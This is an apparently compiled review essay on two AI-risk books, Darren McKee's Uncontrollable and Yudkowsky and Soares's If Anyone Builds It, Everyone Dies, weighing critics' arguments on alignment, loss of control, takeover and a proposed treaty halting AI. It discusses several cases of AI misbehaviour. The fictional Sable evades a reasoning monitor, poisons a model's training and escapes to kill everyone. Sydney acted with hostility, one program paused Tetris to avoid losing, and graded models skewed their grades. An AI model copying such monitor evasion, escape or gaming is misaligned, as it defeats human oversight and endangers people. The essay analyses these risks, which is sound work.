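Peter McCluskey reviewed the book on his blog 14 months after it appeared. In Bayesian Investor's *Uncontrollable* (2025), he calls the book by far the best introduction to AI risk for people who know little about AI. He already knew nearly everything in it, but it prompted him to rethink some questions he had neglected for years. Most of his review is complaints, which he estimates reduce the book's value by about 10%.

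### Cookies and neural networks

The book's three parts roughly cover what intelligence and AI are, why superintelligence could be dangerous, and what people can do about it.

In the first chapter, which is hardly about AI, McKee points out that, as far as anyone knows, only humans have ever baked cookies. He explained why this matters in *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), a conversation with Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking. People can make cookies, cars and computers because they understand the world well enough to rearrange matter as they like. An AI with more insight might find possibilities that people have missed. Researchers only recently discovered, for instance, that ordinary Wi-Fi signals can reveal where people are in a room.

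The example works well for beginners, but it overstates the role of intelligence. Nobody could bake a cookie alone from nothing, because it takes farmers, millers, oven makers and recipes that people improved over centuries. A very clever machine might also need experiments, equipment and people's help, although it would start with most of what humanity has written down.

The lesson is also easy to misread. McKee's point in the interview was roughly that a machine might one day have the same kind of power, but the reviewer for The Charlatan, a student newspaper in Ottawa, took the cookies to show how human intelligence differs from AI.

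McKee then explains neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. A network consists of many simple units with connections of different strengths. During training, a procedure repeatedly adjusts these strengths to improve the network's answers. People write the procedure, but the finished network is an enormous list of numbers that nobody chose one by one. This is why, as McKee says, no one can say precisely why ChatGPT gave a particular answer.

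McKee thinks the hardest passage in the book is his account of how image generators work. He kept it because readers who are told only that experts don't understand AI can't see how that could be true. The Charlatan's reviewer remembered mainly that the networks imitate the brain, and thought this explained AI's rapid progress. The networks resemble the brain only loosely, and the resemblance matters much less to McKee's argument than the fact that nobody writes the networks' rules.

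### A shifting definition

McKee's definition of superintelligence is weaker than the usual one, and it changes during the book. Early on, it means AI "more intelligent than most of us". Later it means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human expert. A system that matched good professionals in every field, such as lawyers at drafting contracts and radiologists at reading X-rays, would meet the second definition. Bostrom's superintelligence has to far exceed the best people.

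McCluskey objects to this, though he thinks McKee clearly means something that might be powerful enough to destroy the world. The problem is that a weak definition makes it easier to believe that superintelligence will come soon, while a strong one makes it easier to believe that it will be dangerous. A reader who combines the early date from the weak definition with the danger from the strong one reaches a conclusion that neither definition supports.

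McKee could reply that expert-level AI would be dangerous enough, because it would have every profession's skills at once and could work faster than people and run in many copies. That may be right, but it is a different argument from the one about a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a mouse's.

### Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's science fiction includes three laws for robots. A robot must not harm a human or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

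McKee spends a chapter on Asimov's laws of robotics to show that simple rules don't work, before he turns to alignment in general. He asks whether a robot surgeon could cut a patient open to remove a tumour if the cut itself is an injury. He concludes that the laws "are not even remotely viable".

McCluskey thinks today's AI has enough common sense to answer the question about surgery wisely. He used to worry that developers would have to program in something like Asimov's laws before a machine was clever enough to understand them. He thought that by 2025 AI understood the laws better than 90% of people do, and that developers could still at least partly change its goals.

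McCluskey is more worried about the words "by doing nothing". A robot that fully obeyed them would stop people spending money on beer, skiing and fancy churches while anyone still had cancer or depression. He put this to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and persuaded it to agree that well over 90% of rich countries' income would go to preventing harm, though he wondered whether it was just telling him what he wanted to hear. The robot would not follow orders until no avoidable harm was left, which might take a very long time. McCluskey thinks McKee almost explains this adequately, and that the laws are close enough to workable that people will be tempted to use them.

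McCluskey would rank obedience above avoiding harm. The robot would then let people go skiing, but it would also obey a murderer. So McKee's general lesson holds up, even though his surgery example has aged badly. How an AI applies a rule depends on how it ranks that rule against others, and people disagree about the ranking.

An AI system can also understand a rule without following it, and McCluskey still has some doubts about how thoroughly training can replace a system's original objective, predicting the next piece of text, with obedience to a set of laws. McKee doesn't discuss this, perhaps because it would make the book more technical than he wants.

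### Losing control without a fight

McKee separates alignment from control, which is whether people can stop an AI that doesn't do what they want. A disaster requires both to fail, because people would have less to fear from a misaligned system they could always stop, and a well-aligned system wouldn't need stopping.

McKee suggests that people might lose control of AI by coming to depend on it, which is quite different from the off-switch argument. He asks readers how much control they have over their own phones. They chose the phone, but they can't easily live without one, or use one without accepting terms they haven't read. The internet is a larger example, since it has no off switch and hospitals and global trade now depend on it. If someone built a switch, it would be a perfect target for terrorists. AI could become just as hard to turn off, because people like what it does and reorganise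 their lives around it.

This is easier to believe than a robot that stops people from unplugging it, since something similar has already happened with other technology. It also makes the danger look milder. Greenberg objected that the internet has no goals and can't outwit anyone, whereas an AI agent might have goals and outwit people. McKee agreed and said this was a reason for more concern.

The analogy can't explain why losing control would kill anyone. McKee describes harm from accidents, from misuse and from systems that seek power for themselves, but McCluskey says that he "doesn't quite explain how misalignment implies extinction". Going only by this book, McCluskey would expect a future like the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after people who live safe, mediocre lives, and he would be confused about why so many experts talk about extinction.

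McCluskey is fairly relaxed about this gap, because few decisions in the near future depend on whether AI would treat us as pets or as our ancestors treated the Neanderthals. The gap seems more serious in a book with a subtitle about saving the world. A permanent *WALL-E* future might count as an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have lost most of its prospects, but many readers would care far more about avoiding extinction than boredom. McCluskey's estimate of the chance of extinction this century fell from 15% to 12% after the book made him rethink alignment, while his estimate for a safe but disappointing future rose to 10%.

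### How the book teaches

Most chapters start with an everyday example. To explain alignment, McKee describes a host who runs out of time to tidy up and stuffs things into a drawer. He also tells the true story of a program that had to avoid losing at Tetris and paused the game forever. He uses four people trying to agree on a pizza to illustrate a different difficulty, deciding whose wishes an AI should follow.

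McKee left out jargon such as "orthogonality thesis" and "Bayesian", and he uses the weather forecast to explain probability. He tried out his examples on friends who knew nothing about AI safety. He spends only about a paragraph on consciousness because, he argues, a virus can do a lot of damage without being conscious. He is almost as brief on whether machines really have goals, saying it is enough for his purposes that they act as if they do.

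Each chapter opens with a short overview and closes with a list of key messages, usually four to eight. McKee had seen something similar in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. He says the lists help people return to the book after they have put it down for weeks and forgotten what they read. The Charlatan's reviewer found the book quick and readable but thought the lists made it repetitive. Both are probably right, since someone who reads the book in a weekend doesn't need the reminders.

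### The argument and its last step

McKee summarised the argument of the book when he announced it. With one premise added from his interview with Greenberg, it goes like this:

1. AI is becoming more capable very quickly.
2. People may not be able to align or control advanced AI.
3. Nobody knows how soon the danger will come or how great it is.
4. The world usually takes years, perhaps decades, to organise itself against a new problem.
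5. So people should act now to make sure that AI is safe.

The fourth premise is McKee's reason for urgency. If preparations take 20 years and the danger is 20 years away, there is no time to spare. As evidence, McKee claimed that the world was no better prepared for another pandemic after covid. Greenberg doubted that McKee really believed this, and McKee conceded that the picture was mixed.

The step from the third premise to the conclusion needs more support. Uncertainty can also be a reason against drastic action because, as Greenberg noted, if nobody knows, then the people who demand it are overconfident too. McKee replies that nobody can be neutral, because a person who does nothing has in effect sided with those who say nothing needs to be done. That is true, but it doesn't tell us which side is right. The same reply applies equally to every danger anyone can imagine, and McKee himself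 says that very little is implausible to an open mind.

He also asks whether you would rather be overprepared or underprepared. The answer depends on how much the preparation costs. Most homeowners would pay 1% of the value of their house to insure it against fire, but hardly anyone would pay half.

A rough calculation shows how much the probability of disaster matters. A measure is worth taking if its expected benefit outweighs its downsides. That benefit is the probability of disaster, multiplied by the share of that risk the measure removes and by the harm the disaster would do. Suppose extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive, and a programme of safety audits would remove 1% of the risk. By comparison, about 60 million people die each year, so if safe AI could have saved a tenth of them, delaying advanced AI by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths.

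| Chance of extinction | Lives the audits save on average | Share of the risk a one-year delay must remove to be worth it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 million | 0.75% |
| 1% | 800,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 75% |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | More than all of it |

The audits look worthwhile in every row, unless they are extremely expensive. The delay is an easy choice if the risk is 10% but a mistake if it is 0.01%. So someone who is very unsure about the risk has good reason to support cheap precautions, but needs a much firmer estimate before supporting costly ones. Anyone who, like Bostrom, also counts the people who might live in the future will accept far higher costs.

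McKee cites experts' figure of a 10% chance of extinction and asks whether you would use a phone that had a 10% chance of blowing up. The question assumes a number that sceptics dispute. The cases also differ because you could buy another phone, whereas refusing to use AI doesn't stop other people from building it. Two Goodreads reviewers disliked the comparison. One called it "unpleasant emotional needling", and the other thought it damaged McKee's credibility, though she finished the book more open to the argument.

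The calculation also assumes that the precautions work. A measure that backfires makes things worse, and does more damage the greater the risk is.

### A modest moonshot

McKee calls for a moonshot, a programme to "develop safe, advanced AI in this decade". In the book and in interviews about it he proposes:

- much more money for research on AI safety, including public money for work on alignment
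- independent audits and tests of powerful models, before training as well as before release
- licences for the companies that build them
- legal liability for the harm they cause
- records of who owns the most powerful computer chips and how they use them
- better security at AI companies, and more openness about their systems
- labels on content made by AI
- international agreements, for which he takes the bans on human cloning as a precedent

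McCluskey thinks these proposals are much too timid for a moonshot. They remind him more of the Department of Homeland Security than of NASA in the 1960s, and he expects them to make people think 10% more carefully before continuing much as before. He thinks labels would catch amateur fakes, but a professional disinformation agency or a misaligned superintelligence would ignore the law. He considers liability one of the safer ideas, though if it slowed American companies too much, the most powerful AI might come from countries with weaker courts.

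The moonshot analogy fits research funding best, but the Apollo programme could hire rocket scientists who had already proved their expertise. Alignment researchers don't agree on which approaches are promising, and McKee has no plan for deciding whom to trust. McCluskey wanted to call this a serious flaw in the book, but he admits with regret that it describes the leading safety plans fairly accurately.

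Greenberg doubted that rules like these would stop anyone from building AGI, or even reveal that someone was about to. Tests that worked on one generation of AI might fail on the next if its abilities jumped suddenly. McKee suggested requiring companies to write down, before training a new model, what they expect it to be able to do. If a company's predictions keep coming true, it has earned some trust. If they are badly wrong, it doesn't understand what it is building, and regulators should give it less freedom to continue. This is one of his better ideas because it takes little effort and a regulator could use it without settling any argument about extinction, though it would do little if the first surprise were a very large one.

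Most of the measures on the list are cheap and could be reversed by a government, so McKee's argument from uncertainty supports them quite well. It gives much less support to the moonshot, which would be expensive and might not work.

McKee asks readers to tell their friends what they have learned, to volunteer or donate to groups that work on AI safety, and to consider a career in it. He also asks them to contact their political representatives, which he thinks is probably the most effective thing they can do. On page 15, in a passage he later posted in *Darren McKee's Shortform*, he warns that small groups of people are largely deciding what happens with AI, and that if readers don't get involved, "they will decide your future for you". This argument doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, since someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy might still want a say in what AI companies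 do.

### The cover, and what McKee said later

The title states as fact what the book presents only as a possibility. McKee defended it on the forum where he announced the book, writing that a title and cover have to be intriguing and immediately clear. He said he could have chosen a question mark or a less dramatic image, but he was alarmed that the heads of leading AI companies believe their own product could cause extinction, and this "drove the cover". The inside, he added, "is more nuanced and cautious."

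McKee told Greenberg that all knowledge is uncertain, with or without a question mark, and that the subtitle refers to a threat, not a certainty. He had also made an effort to keep robot heads and glowing eyes off the cover. This is a reasonable defence of a book that has to compete for attention, but the caution is all in the chapters, and far more people will see the cover than read them. One Goodreads reader who recommended the book called it sober "despite the cover".

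McKee has continued to promote the original book. In January 2026 The SGEM (2026), a podcast on emergency medicine, introduced him as the author of the 2023 book. A supporter had already offered free copies in *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee*. McKee says that people who read it seem to like it, and that its reach is limited because he doesn't have a famous name, a large following or an institution behind him.

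In the same forum comments, written after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, McKee explained why he hadn't called for a halt to AI. He thought arguing for something desirable, safe innovation, was a better strategy than arguing against something. He added that strong enough safety requirements might slow or restrict development anyway. He doesn't say there what should happen if no company can meet the requirements. One Goodreads reader got the impression that McKee might then ban AGI research altogether.

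## Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

McKee argues that people should prepare for superintelligence because nobody knows how dangerous it would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written for the general public, they argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and ask governments to ban it worldwide.

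Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) announced the American and British editions on 16 September.

*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk*, recounts that Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under another name, to build a superintelligence. He soon came to think that such a machine would be dangerous and changed the institute's purpose. Soares joined in 2014 and is now its president. Collier thinks most people in AI safety probably chose the field because of Yudkowsky, directly or indirectly. MIRI has nonetheless become isolated within the field because its staff think nearly everyone else's plans are hopeless.

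### What the book claims

The book has three parts. The first explains why a superintelligence would want things its makers never intended, and why people would lose a conflict with it. The second tells a story in which an AI called Sable kills everyone. The third explains what governments and ordinary people should do to prevent this.

The title is conditional, and critics who accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of calling doom inevitable overlook the "if". Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when anyone will build superintelligence, and they hope nobody will. Their claim covers machines built with "anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a report by MIRI's governance researchers.

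Given that condition, though, Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone would die. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, guesses that MIRI puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 95 to 99%, though he finds its staff cagey about giving a number. His own estimate is below 25%. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed international agreement, from May 2026, is milder than the book's title. It calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome", which would be true even if the probability were 60%.

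The argument has four premises:

1. Developers grow modern AI by training it, and nobody designs what it will want.
2. Training a system to behave in a certain way doesn't determine what it ends up wanting.
3. A superintelligence that wanted something else would have no reason to keep people alive, and people couldn't stop it.
4. People would get no second try, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

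### Grown, not designed

As McKee also explains, training sets the numbers in a neural network, and nobody chooses them one by one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that developers can't write good values into an AI by hand or read its values to check them.

One of their examples is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up the journalist Kevin Roose's marriage, though nobody at Microsoft had asked for that. Collier replies that Sydney acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is hardly alien, and that developers have since dealt with the problem fairly well. By September 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare. She agrees that the methods that worked on a small model might not work on a much more capable one, but she thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should have mentioned those methods.

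Her more damaging objection is that Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006, when he assumed people would write AI by hand, that AI would end up with strange values. If the conclusion is the same for both kinds of AI, it can't depend on the fact that modern AI is grown. She adds that modern systems learn from human writing, which might make them less alien than the hand-written kind.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends Yudkowsky and Soares by saying that they know today's systems are different and have explained why the differences don't change the answer. That is a fair defence of their consistency, but it also means that a reader who accepts the whole chapter on training has learned only that nobody can guarantee an AI's values. Whether those values turn out badly is a separate question, which they address by appealing to evolution.

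### The comparison with human evolution

Natural selection favoured whichever genes led to more surviving offspring, but it gave people hunger, lust, a taste for status and many other drives rather than a desire to spread their genes. These drives led to children in the conditions of the distant past. Today they also lead to contraception, start-ups and fentanyl use, and some people join monasteries. Someone who knew only what selection had favoured could not have predicted any of this.

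Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI is similar. A company rewards a system for following instructions or keeping users engaged, and gets a system with a mix of wants that happened to produce the right behaviour during training. Once the system has more power and options, those wants could produce entirely different behaviour.

The boat-racing program's designers had picked the wrong reward, but if the comparison with evolution holds, even a perfect reward might produce a system that pursues something else.

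In a *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, a disappointed reader wrote that it seems more natural to expect a system trained to do a task to want to do that task than to want something vastly different and more harmful. He wanted examples of such a mismatch in real systems. Human history shows that a mismatch can happen, but it is only one case.

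The philosopher William MacAskill, who also reviewed the book, thought the parallels with evolution were quite bad. One of his main points was that developers can test a model in a wide range of situations, whereas natural selection could not check how people would behave around contraceptives before contraceptives existed. A commenter on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, answered that nobody can test a model in the situations that matter. Testing does give developers an advantage that natural selection never had, though a capable system may recognise a test.

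Another critic, writing in Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, doubted that AI must want anything and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that it must. When he reposted the review, he added evidence against his own view. Anthropic, an AI company, had asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished". The models gave good grades about 74% of the time. When Anthropic told them, in a fresh session, that *good* grades would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3%.

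The models apparently adjusted their grades to protect someone, which looks a lot like a want, and a rather human one. So the experiment supports the claim that wants can appear without anyone designing them, but not the claim that those wants will be alien.

### Why people would lose

Collier quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an AI with "strange alien purposes" would have more efficient ways to pursue them than helping people to flourish. They compare the chance that it would help people anyway to the chance that people would happen to build every house from a prime number of stones. They treat their view as close to obvious, which irritates Collier, though she grants that they go on to answer objections that an AI might find people useful, trade with them, keep them as pets or not care enough to kill them.

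A reader of Mowshowitz's post raised the first of these in some detail. A superintelligence would run on chips, which wear out, and replacing them takes a supply chain that depends on tens of millions of people, so the reader argued that it would be insane to kill those people. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree up to a point, since Sable waits until it has its own factories. The disagreement is about whether machines could ever run that whole supply chain, which the reader doubted.

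Gary Marcus, who had questioned some of Barrat's claims in 2013, reviewed the book for *The Times Literary Supplement*. According to Mowshowitz, Marcus pointed out that existing AI has shown no malice and argued that people might fight back successfully if a machine's first attack failed. Mowshowitz answers that Yudkowsky and Soares expect indifference, not malice. He also thinks Marcus is wrong about people fighting back, but adds that this hardly matters, because even a large chance of a superintelligence winning is reason enough not to build one.

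This kind of reply comes up again and again in the debate. It defends the book's advice by giving up some of its certainty.

### The premise that makes it near-certain

Engineers usually learn from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that with superintelligence, "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." They argue that tests on a system too weak to take over can't establish for certain how a stronger one will behave, and that if the stronger one goes wrong, nobody will be left to fix it.

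Suppose each attempt to build a superintelligence has a one in ten chance of giving it safe goals. With a single try, the chance of disaster is 90%. If people could survive their failures and try ten times, the chance that every attempt failed would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, even if they learned nothing from their mistakes.

Having only one try doesn't guarantee failure. A heart surgeon gets one try with each patient and usually succeeds, because she has practised on others. The title's near-certain prediction therefore depends on a further claim, that practice on weaker AI won't teach people enough to succeed on the first dangerous one.

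Collier thinks this claim depends on a *fast takeoff*, in which AI jumps quickly from below human ability to far above it. If progress is gradual, the last safe system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, so people can learn from the safe one. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the ability of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. The book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends the idea.

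Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. According to Mowshowitz, Harms argues that several AIs of similar strength would be more dangerous than one, because competition leaves their makers less room for error and less to spend on safety. Collier responded in the comments that she thinks there is a pretty strong argument that gradual progress *might* make people safe, though she wasn't claiming that it does. She thinks the book doesn't deal with this argument.

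In the same exchange, she quotes Harms as saying that the "It" in the title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. This definition makes the title much easier to defend, perhaps too easy, since almost anyone would agree that building such a machine would be a catastrophe. People would then disagree about how likely a company is to build one when it tries to build something else.

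Even some of the book's defenders think AI's slow climb from village idiot to Einstein matters. Jeffrey Ladish, answering Collier, conceded that Yudkowsky's old prediction was quite wrong, and that AIs which are not yet strongly superhuman might help people work out how to align later ones. Mowshowitz calls this a major source of hope, although he expects this period to last years rather than decades.

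MacAskill's version of the objection is more general. Replying under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. Bensinger had pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares consider present research insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure it is insufficient, when the research might benefit from nearly human-level AI and from extra time gained through other safety measures. One commenter asks in return how anyone can be confident that the research *will* be enough.

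Both questions are reasonable, but they bear on different claims. Not knowing whether the research will be enough is a good reason not to gamble on it, but it is no reason to think that failure is 95% likely. The reviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reached much the same verdict, listing three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't settled and perhaps couldn't: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

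### Authors who have been wrong before

Some readers will judge Yudkowsky and Soares's record instead of their argument. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, published in *The Guardian*, Shariatmadari (2025) responds to their remark that people have played down many catastrophic risks throughout history, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. He points out that many predicted catastrophes never happened, and that Yudkowsky himself once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But he adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right, and that readers have every incentive not to believe Yudkowsky.

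Alexander thinks most of the bad arguments he hears against the risk come from an incentive to dismiss it. If the danger is real, it changes everything, which would be inconvenient, and since it isn't obviously real, people decide that it must be false. He admits to treating warnings about falling sperm counts the same way. The habit has some merit, since fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and the disaster never arrived. But it also led people to dismiss covid while it was still confined to China.

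He wishes Yudkowsky and Soares had explained why AI is an exception to a rule of thumb that usually works, since most of their readers will be relying on that rule.

### Gods, chatbots and Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares use a lot of parables. In one, set two million years ago, gods play a board game with species as their pieces. The god of the apes announces that it has nearly won, because of the apes' brains. The god of the redwoods objects that nobody can think their way into orbit, and that a species would have to evolve a metabolism that makes rocket fuel to get there. The story makes it easier to see that someone who lists a creature's physical abilities may miss what intelligence could do with them.

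Another series concerns Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged that becomes a superintelligence. In the simplest version, it cages people and forces them to chat happily forever. Yudkowsky and Soares then add complications. Mink might prefer artificial chat partners and kill the real ones. It might discover that gibberish triggers its sense of engagement better than conversation does, much as opioids trigger human pleasure. It might prefer angry partners. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the simplest version a toy and expect many complications at once, so nobody could guess the result from what the company asked for.

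The Mink example corrects the common mistake of imagining that a misaligned AI would simply take its instructions too far. It can't show how likely any of its outcomes is, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose them all.

The book's longest story is set in the near future. A company called DeepAI finds that its new model, Sable, gets much smarter when it runs on more chips at once, and sets it to work on hard mathematics with all the chips the company has. DeepAI has forbidden Sable to improve itself, and a smaller AI monitors its reasoning, but Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the monitor doesn't catch and decides to escape. DeepAI plans to release only a weaker version to the public, so Sable finds a way to plant its new aims in that version's training.

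Copies of the public version find one another, steal Sable's program and pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency. Some people help because they believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable still needs humans to keep the power on, so it releases a virus that feels like a mild cold but a month later gives people an average of twelve kinds of cancer. People desperate for cures give it more and more computing power. Once it has enough robots and factories of its own, it either kills everyone directly or keeps building until the waste heat boils the oceans.

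The Sable story offers one possible answer to people who can't imagine how a computer program could kill anybody. But Alexander objects that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the sudden jump in Sable's ability to an invented technique, which settles their main dispute with moderates in their own favour. Moderates expect many AIs to improve over several years, with plenty of chances to notice trouble. Alexander says that if Yudkowsky and Soares think a jump is likely, they should have argued for it. Mowshowitz answers that the jump is very mild and the book's argument doesn't rely on it. He also thinks Sable has to work much harder than a real AI would, because people would probably put a real one in charge without any plague. Alexander agrees with him on this point.

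Marcus objected that a string of improbable events is very improbable. If a takeover needs five steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time. Mowshowitz replied that the book describes an AI with backup plans. If it had three independent ways to achieve each step, each step would succeed 87.5% of the time and the whole plan about 51%. However, this calculation assumes that the three ways fail independently, and a single discovery by the police or a rival company might ruin all of them at once.

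### The website behind the book

QR codes at the end of each chapter lead to a website that is much more detailed than the book. According to MIRI's *Resources for Introduction*, the book covers the whole core argument, and the site is for readers with a particular question or objection. MIRI doesn't expect anyone to read the site from beginning to end, and readers can submit questions it doesn't cover.

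The book and the site cover different questions. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 6*, for instance, refers readers to the book for how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone, and explains why it would be risky to try to contain a superintelligence or keep up with it. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 12* addresses the objection that people must accept some risk because nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe.

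This arrangement keeps the book short, but it makes complaints about missing arguments hard to judge, because Yudkowsky and Soares may well have answered an objection online. Few readers will look for the answer there.

### The proposed halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty that stops AI from becoming more capable, and they expect it to last for decades. Members of Congress had asked MIRI for specific proposals, and the site includes MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft describes its numbers as guesses and says that its authors are not experts on policy or international law.

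The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows exactly when further progress would produce such a system, so the treaty would also ban work that brings it materially closer. Before training a model, developers can't reliably predict what it will be able to do, so the treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

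| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers report it first, and inspectors can monitor, refuse or pause it |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, except where two-thirds of the treaty's council agree |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
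| Running existing models on monitored chips | Allowed, if inspectors can verify the use |
| Owning linked chips with more power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as much computation as the treaty would allow. The treaty would therefore set AI development back as well as stop it. People could keep using existing chatbots.

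Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private owners. That many chips could reach the reporting threshold in about a week and the prohibited level in two years. The book sets the limit at eight chips, and the draft doubles it to sixteen. MIRI says that such small clusters might be difficult to find.

The treaty would also restrict research, because otherwise someone might discover how to train a dangerous AI with fewer operations, and the limits would stop working. Signatories would have to ban or monitor work on more efficient training, on methods that spread training across many small computers, on better AI chips and on kinds of AI other than machine learning. Inspectors could interview researchers who used to work in these areas and track where they are employed.

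A new agency would enforce all this. Its council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The agency would track chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries that refused to join would normally be unable to buy them. Governments would punish their own citizens for banned research. If a country kept breaking the rules, other countries might destroy its chips. Abecassis, who works on governance at MIRI, compares the arrangement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals.

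In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say outright that the alliance should bomb a rogue state's data centres if nothing else works, even if that state threatens nuclear war. Alexander thinks this follows from their view that data centres are more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he considers it close to how countries already treat illegal nuclear programmes. Still, he would have played it down because their opponents love to quote it.

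### Whether a halt would help

Alexander does not doubt that the major powers could enforce such a treaty once they had agreed to it, but he asks how anyone would get them to agree. He compares working out the detailed rules to socialists discussing which jobs they will have after the revolution. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly answer that leaders should say publicly that they would stop if others did, so that no country has to go first. They say everyone else should protest, vote and talk to people they know.

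MacAskill called the proposal extremely unlikely to happen. He thinks it could do harm if governments carried it out badly, for example by stopping the leading companies while others caught up, which would leave more competitors if the race resumed. He prefers an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many smaller measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI down at the critical time. A commenter asked how these measures would add up to a delay of several decades, or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone. He also asked why one of them shouldn't be to tell the public about a plan that would actually work.

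Whether a halt is worth it depends heavily on the risk of extinction. If safe AI would otherwise prevent 6 million deaths a year, as in the calculation about McKee's proposals, a 30-year halt would result in 180 million deaths. At a 95% risk of extinction, 7.6 billion of the people now alive would die on average, so the halt is worth it if it removes 2.4% of that risk. At 10%, it has to remove 22.5%. At 1%, where the average loss is 80 million lives, it isn't worth it even if it removes all of the risk. So a person who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident could still support their treaty at 10% or 20%, but would have to believe that the halt would work quite well and that no less harmful measure would do as much. MacAskill says he knows nobody who puts the risk at 10% and also thinks a global halt is the only workable way to reduce it.

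A halt also needs a way to end. In a discussion of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, one participant responded to the complaint that the treaty has no exit plan by noting that it creates a body that can change the rules. That body would still need a reason to relax them. According to Alexander, the book doesn't say exactly how to use the time during a halt, but tentatively suggests making people more intelligent and having them work on alignment.

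### Blunt or moderate

When Alexander was awarding grants for AI safety, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with Harvard graduates or famous scientists, and MIRI replied "moral clarity". MIRI believes the public is tired of carefully tested messages and will respond to a plain statement of the danger. Moderates believe a cautious tone keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. Alexander thinks both sides are sincere, and notes that each also considers its own message better publicity.

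MacAskill's worry comes partly from experience. He once approached a potential donor who took the risk seriously and could have doubled the money going to AI safety. The attempt failed because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, considered that a dumb idea and was annoyed to hear it. MacAskill suspects that an earlier article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was to blame. He also fears that readers who believe only a decades-long global ban can save them will give up, as he thinks some people have over climate change. But he doesn't think these concerns justify misleading anyone, and he is unsure whether Yudkowsky and Soares do more good or harm overall.

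On the other side, Alexander recalls that about fifteen years ago Yudkowsky decided to help AI safety by writing Harry Potter fan fiction. Alexander gently advised against it, but he still meets talented students who say in private that the story brought them into the field. That is an impressive record for an odd idea, though persuading clever students is very different from persuading the governments of China and the United States.

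Mowshowitz argues that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot honestly ask for less, since they believe smaller measures would achieve very little. He adds that movements with extreme demands have sometimes won, citing abolitionism, communism and fascism.

Some of the disagreement about the book concerns its style. *Book Review*, from the AI news site Transformer, says the book should be a wake-up call but calls it "such a chore to read", while Timothy Lee, who is sceptical of the main argument, found the book surprisingly well written. Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, says that *The New York Times* likened the book to Scientology, and that his own view lies between that and the highest praise. Kelsey Piper argues in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that when a book claims we are all about to die, the only question that matters is whether it is right.

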